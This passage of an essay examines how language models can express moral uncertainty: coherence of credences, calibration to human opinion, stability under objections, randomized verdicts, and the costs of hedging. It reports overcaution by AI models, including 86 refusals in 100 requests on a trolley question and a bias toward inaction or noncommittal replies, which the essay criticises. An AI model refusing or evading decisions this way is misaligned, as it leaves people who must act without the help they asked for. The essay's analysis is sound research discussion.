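
Answers that would otherwise contradict each other can be consistent if they state uncertainty. Nokhiz and colleagues translated models' replies into formal logic to find contradictions. In one example, distributing resources equally was a strict obligation according to one reply, but favouring the busiest branches might be justified according to another. These conflict as flat claims, but a model could consistently have a credence of 0.7 that equal distribution is obligatory and 0.3 that favouring the busiest branches is permissible. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 would be inconsistent, because the two claims can't both be true and so their credences can't sum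 to more than 1.

Researchers can also test a model's coherence without asking it for numbers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of transitivity, which requires that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The test presents two short moral stories, labelled 1 and 2, reads the model's probabilities for those two tokens directly, and rescales them to add up to 1.

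Rescaling can hide uncertainty that the model would have stated. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.3, "2" has 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to the first words of replies such as "It depends". The rescaled result is 75–25, which looks like a clear preference. The test also turns off the models' reasoning, so it can't show whether a preference would change with reasoning.

Coherence is a reasonable minimum standard, and people can apply it without agreeing about ethics. But it is a weak standard, because a model could be 99% confident in a monstrous moral theory and still be perfectly coherent.

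A more demanding standard compares the model's confidence with informed human opinion. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models assess their own performance, includes a moral task of this kind. One question is whether it is more moral to tell a classmate that she seems to have gained weight or to stare openly at a disfigured woman, and the "correct" option is the one on which people agree. A model's confidence on this task can be well calibrated as a prediction of what people think, which is useful but differs from confidence that an act is right.

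In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert judgments. They object that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to compare with. They would prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within the range of reasonable views, which only 10 of the 69 papers did.

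The opinions people report also depend on how a survey asks for them. A model trained to match the forced choices in the drinking example would state high confidence in favour of the lighter drinker, but would be badly overconfident by the standard of the survey that allowed a coin flip. It is also hard to call these opinions "informed", since most surveys sample whoever signs up, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* warns that its human data come mainly from Western, educated and rich populations.

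A model that matches human uncertainty won't necessarily match human verdicts either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also used cases that had divided people in Boerstler and colleagues' experiments. The models agreed with people where more than 90% of them typically chose the same patient, but in several contested cases, most models consistently chose the patient that the majority of people had rejected. Adding "but I'm not sure" to those verdicts would make them more modest, but the same patient would get the kidney.

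Under the last standard, stability on reflection, 80% confidence is appropriate if the model would keep its verdict 80% of the time after considering the strongest objections. This is the most practical of the three standards because researchers can test it by challenging the model and counting how often it changes its verdict.

The closest available evidence concerns rewording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a modest correlation between variation in a model's answers to identical requests and changes after rewording, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to as high as 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Squaring these figures suggests that variation across identical requests accounts for only about 5% to 24% of the differences in how easily rewording changed the verdicts. Even a model that accurately reported the spread of its own answers would therefore give users only a rough warning that the verdict might change.

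Keeping a verdict when the question is reworded is also different from keeping it when someone argues against it. A stubborn model could claim certainty, reject every objection, and get a perfect score, so the test would be meaningful only if some of the objections ought to change the verdict.

A model can score well on any calibration standard while giving uninformative answers. If the reference standard favours the first option in half of a set of questions, a model that answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Good stated uncertainty also has to be higher for hard cases than for easy ones, and the fine-tuned models in the kidney study failed to learn this.

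### Stated odds and sampled frequencies

A mismatch between a model's verdicts and its stated credences in the credence test isn't necessarily a fault, because an uncertain agent following a rule that gives one answer would repeat that answer.

| Stated credence that A is better | Share of replies choosing A | A possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | The model follows the option most likely to be right |
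| 60% | 0% | The model gives more weight to the stakes, which favour B |
| 60% | 60% | The model randomizes by credence, or imitates divided opinion |
| 95% | 60% | The stated credence or the verdicts are probably unreliable |

The first two rows are the most useful to users because the verdict stays the same and they can see the doubt. An exact match, as in the third row, would be a success only for someone who already accepts the sortition model or a similar lottery.

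Experiments outside ethics give a reason to doubt that models can produce such a match on purpose. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested models instructed to answer with set probabilities. In one experiment, a model had to return "0", "1" or "2", with a 40% chance of "1". The researchers varied the chance of "2" and ran each version 100 times. Whenever "1" was the most probable answer, as with target probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, the models returned it nearly 100% of the time instead of about 40%.

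Very small changes in the requested odds could have large effects. In another experiment, the model chose between pairs of words. When the researchers changed the odds from 50–50 to 49–51, all of its answers went to the same side for every pair. An agent randomizing correctly would have changed about one answer in a hundred.

*Failure to Mix* gave models the odds instead of having them state their own credences, and its questions had no moral content. Its results still make it harder to interpret a split like o3-mini's as hedging. The tested models failed to randomize when clearly instructed to, while o3-mini gave a 71–29 split without being asked for one. It is simpler to explain that split as a by-product of sampling than as a deliberate lottery.

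### When a changed verdict is justified

An essay in a collection from FASPE, an organization that runs fellowships in professional ethics, describes trolley-problem experiments with earlier versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes argued that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and at other times that it was never acceptable, although the scenarios were logically identical. The essay concludes that the model has no ethical framework of its own. The contradiction alone doesn't prove this, since a model could have a framework and apply it badly. But "never acceptable" expresses certainty, so the replies didn't express any doubt that might have explained the change.

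In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable for each. They think consistency should be the norm, but that a model may depart from it if it has recognizable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent.

Many changes of verdict could meet these conditions. A model might tell one user to keep a friend's secret and tell another to reveal a friend's secret because that friend is in danger. It might also reverse its earlier advice after hearing a good objection, and acknowledge the change. A test that penalized either change would count a sensible response as an error.

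Unannounced changes in a model's verdict between identical requests are much harder to justify. Because the case is the same, the only possible reason for a change is a policy of randomizing. Nash bargaining could justify such a policy for a two-option question, but a user who sees only "Yes" can't tell that the answer was randomized or what the odds were. The reply therefore fails the transparency condition even if randomizing is defensible.

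Adding a fluent justification doesn't solve the problem, because the model might have written an equally fluent one for the opposite verdict. To be transparent about using a lottery, the model would have to say something like "The arguments are closely balanced, so I chose by a 60–40 draw, and A came up." Many users would then ask for the arguments instead.

Stenseke and colleagues criticize recent benchmarks for treating consistency as always good. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluations to rely more on consistency, which 28 of the 69 papers they examined already measured. The two positions are compatible if a test requires the same verdict for identical requests but allows a different one when the facts or arguments change and the reply explains why.

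### The costs of stating uncertainty

Stating uncertainty can become a way to avoid answering. McElfresh and colleagues think that people sometimes choose a coin flip largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid personal responsibility. A company that wants to avoid controversy has a similar motive to prefer noncommittal replies. One of Himmelreich's wordings of the footbridge question produced 86 refusals in 100 requests, which is consistent behaviour but very little help to someone who must decide.

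Declining to choose also has consequences when someone has to act. In the kidney experiment, respondents were told that patients who don't receive the kidney are likely to die within a year. If a model answers "I need more information" and no more is available, a doctor still has to choose a patient. In a trolley case, a user who hears only that the question is difficult may do nothing and let the five people die. The FASPE essay cites a study in which several language models strongly favored inaction even when acting was morally beneficial, so a vague answer could add to an existing bias.

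For this reason, a statement of uncertainty is better when it includes a recommendation. A user can act on "I lean towards not pushing, with about 60% confidence", but not on "there are many perspectives". If more facts would help, the model should say which ones and what difference they would make. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether models can tell when they need more information.

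A user may take "60%" for a measurement, when the number too could depend on wording and chance. The overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found was worse on hard tasks, and contested moral questions may be hard in a similar way. A developer could reduce the risk by asking for the number several times in different wordings and giving users a range, such as "between 50% and 70%".

Some software accepts only "A" or "B" from the model, which leaves no room for an explanation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that systems for ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies, and that they log and review cases where the model declines to choose. Readers can easily mistake frequencies for credences, so the display should label which it shows. If the software must pass on a single verdict, it can use the same one each time and send the uncertainty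 to the person responsible for the decision.
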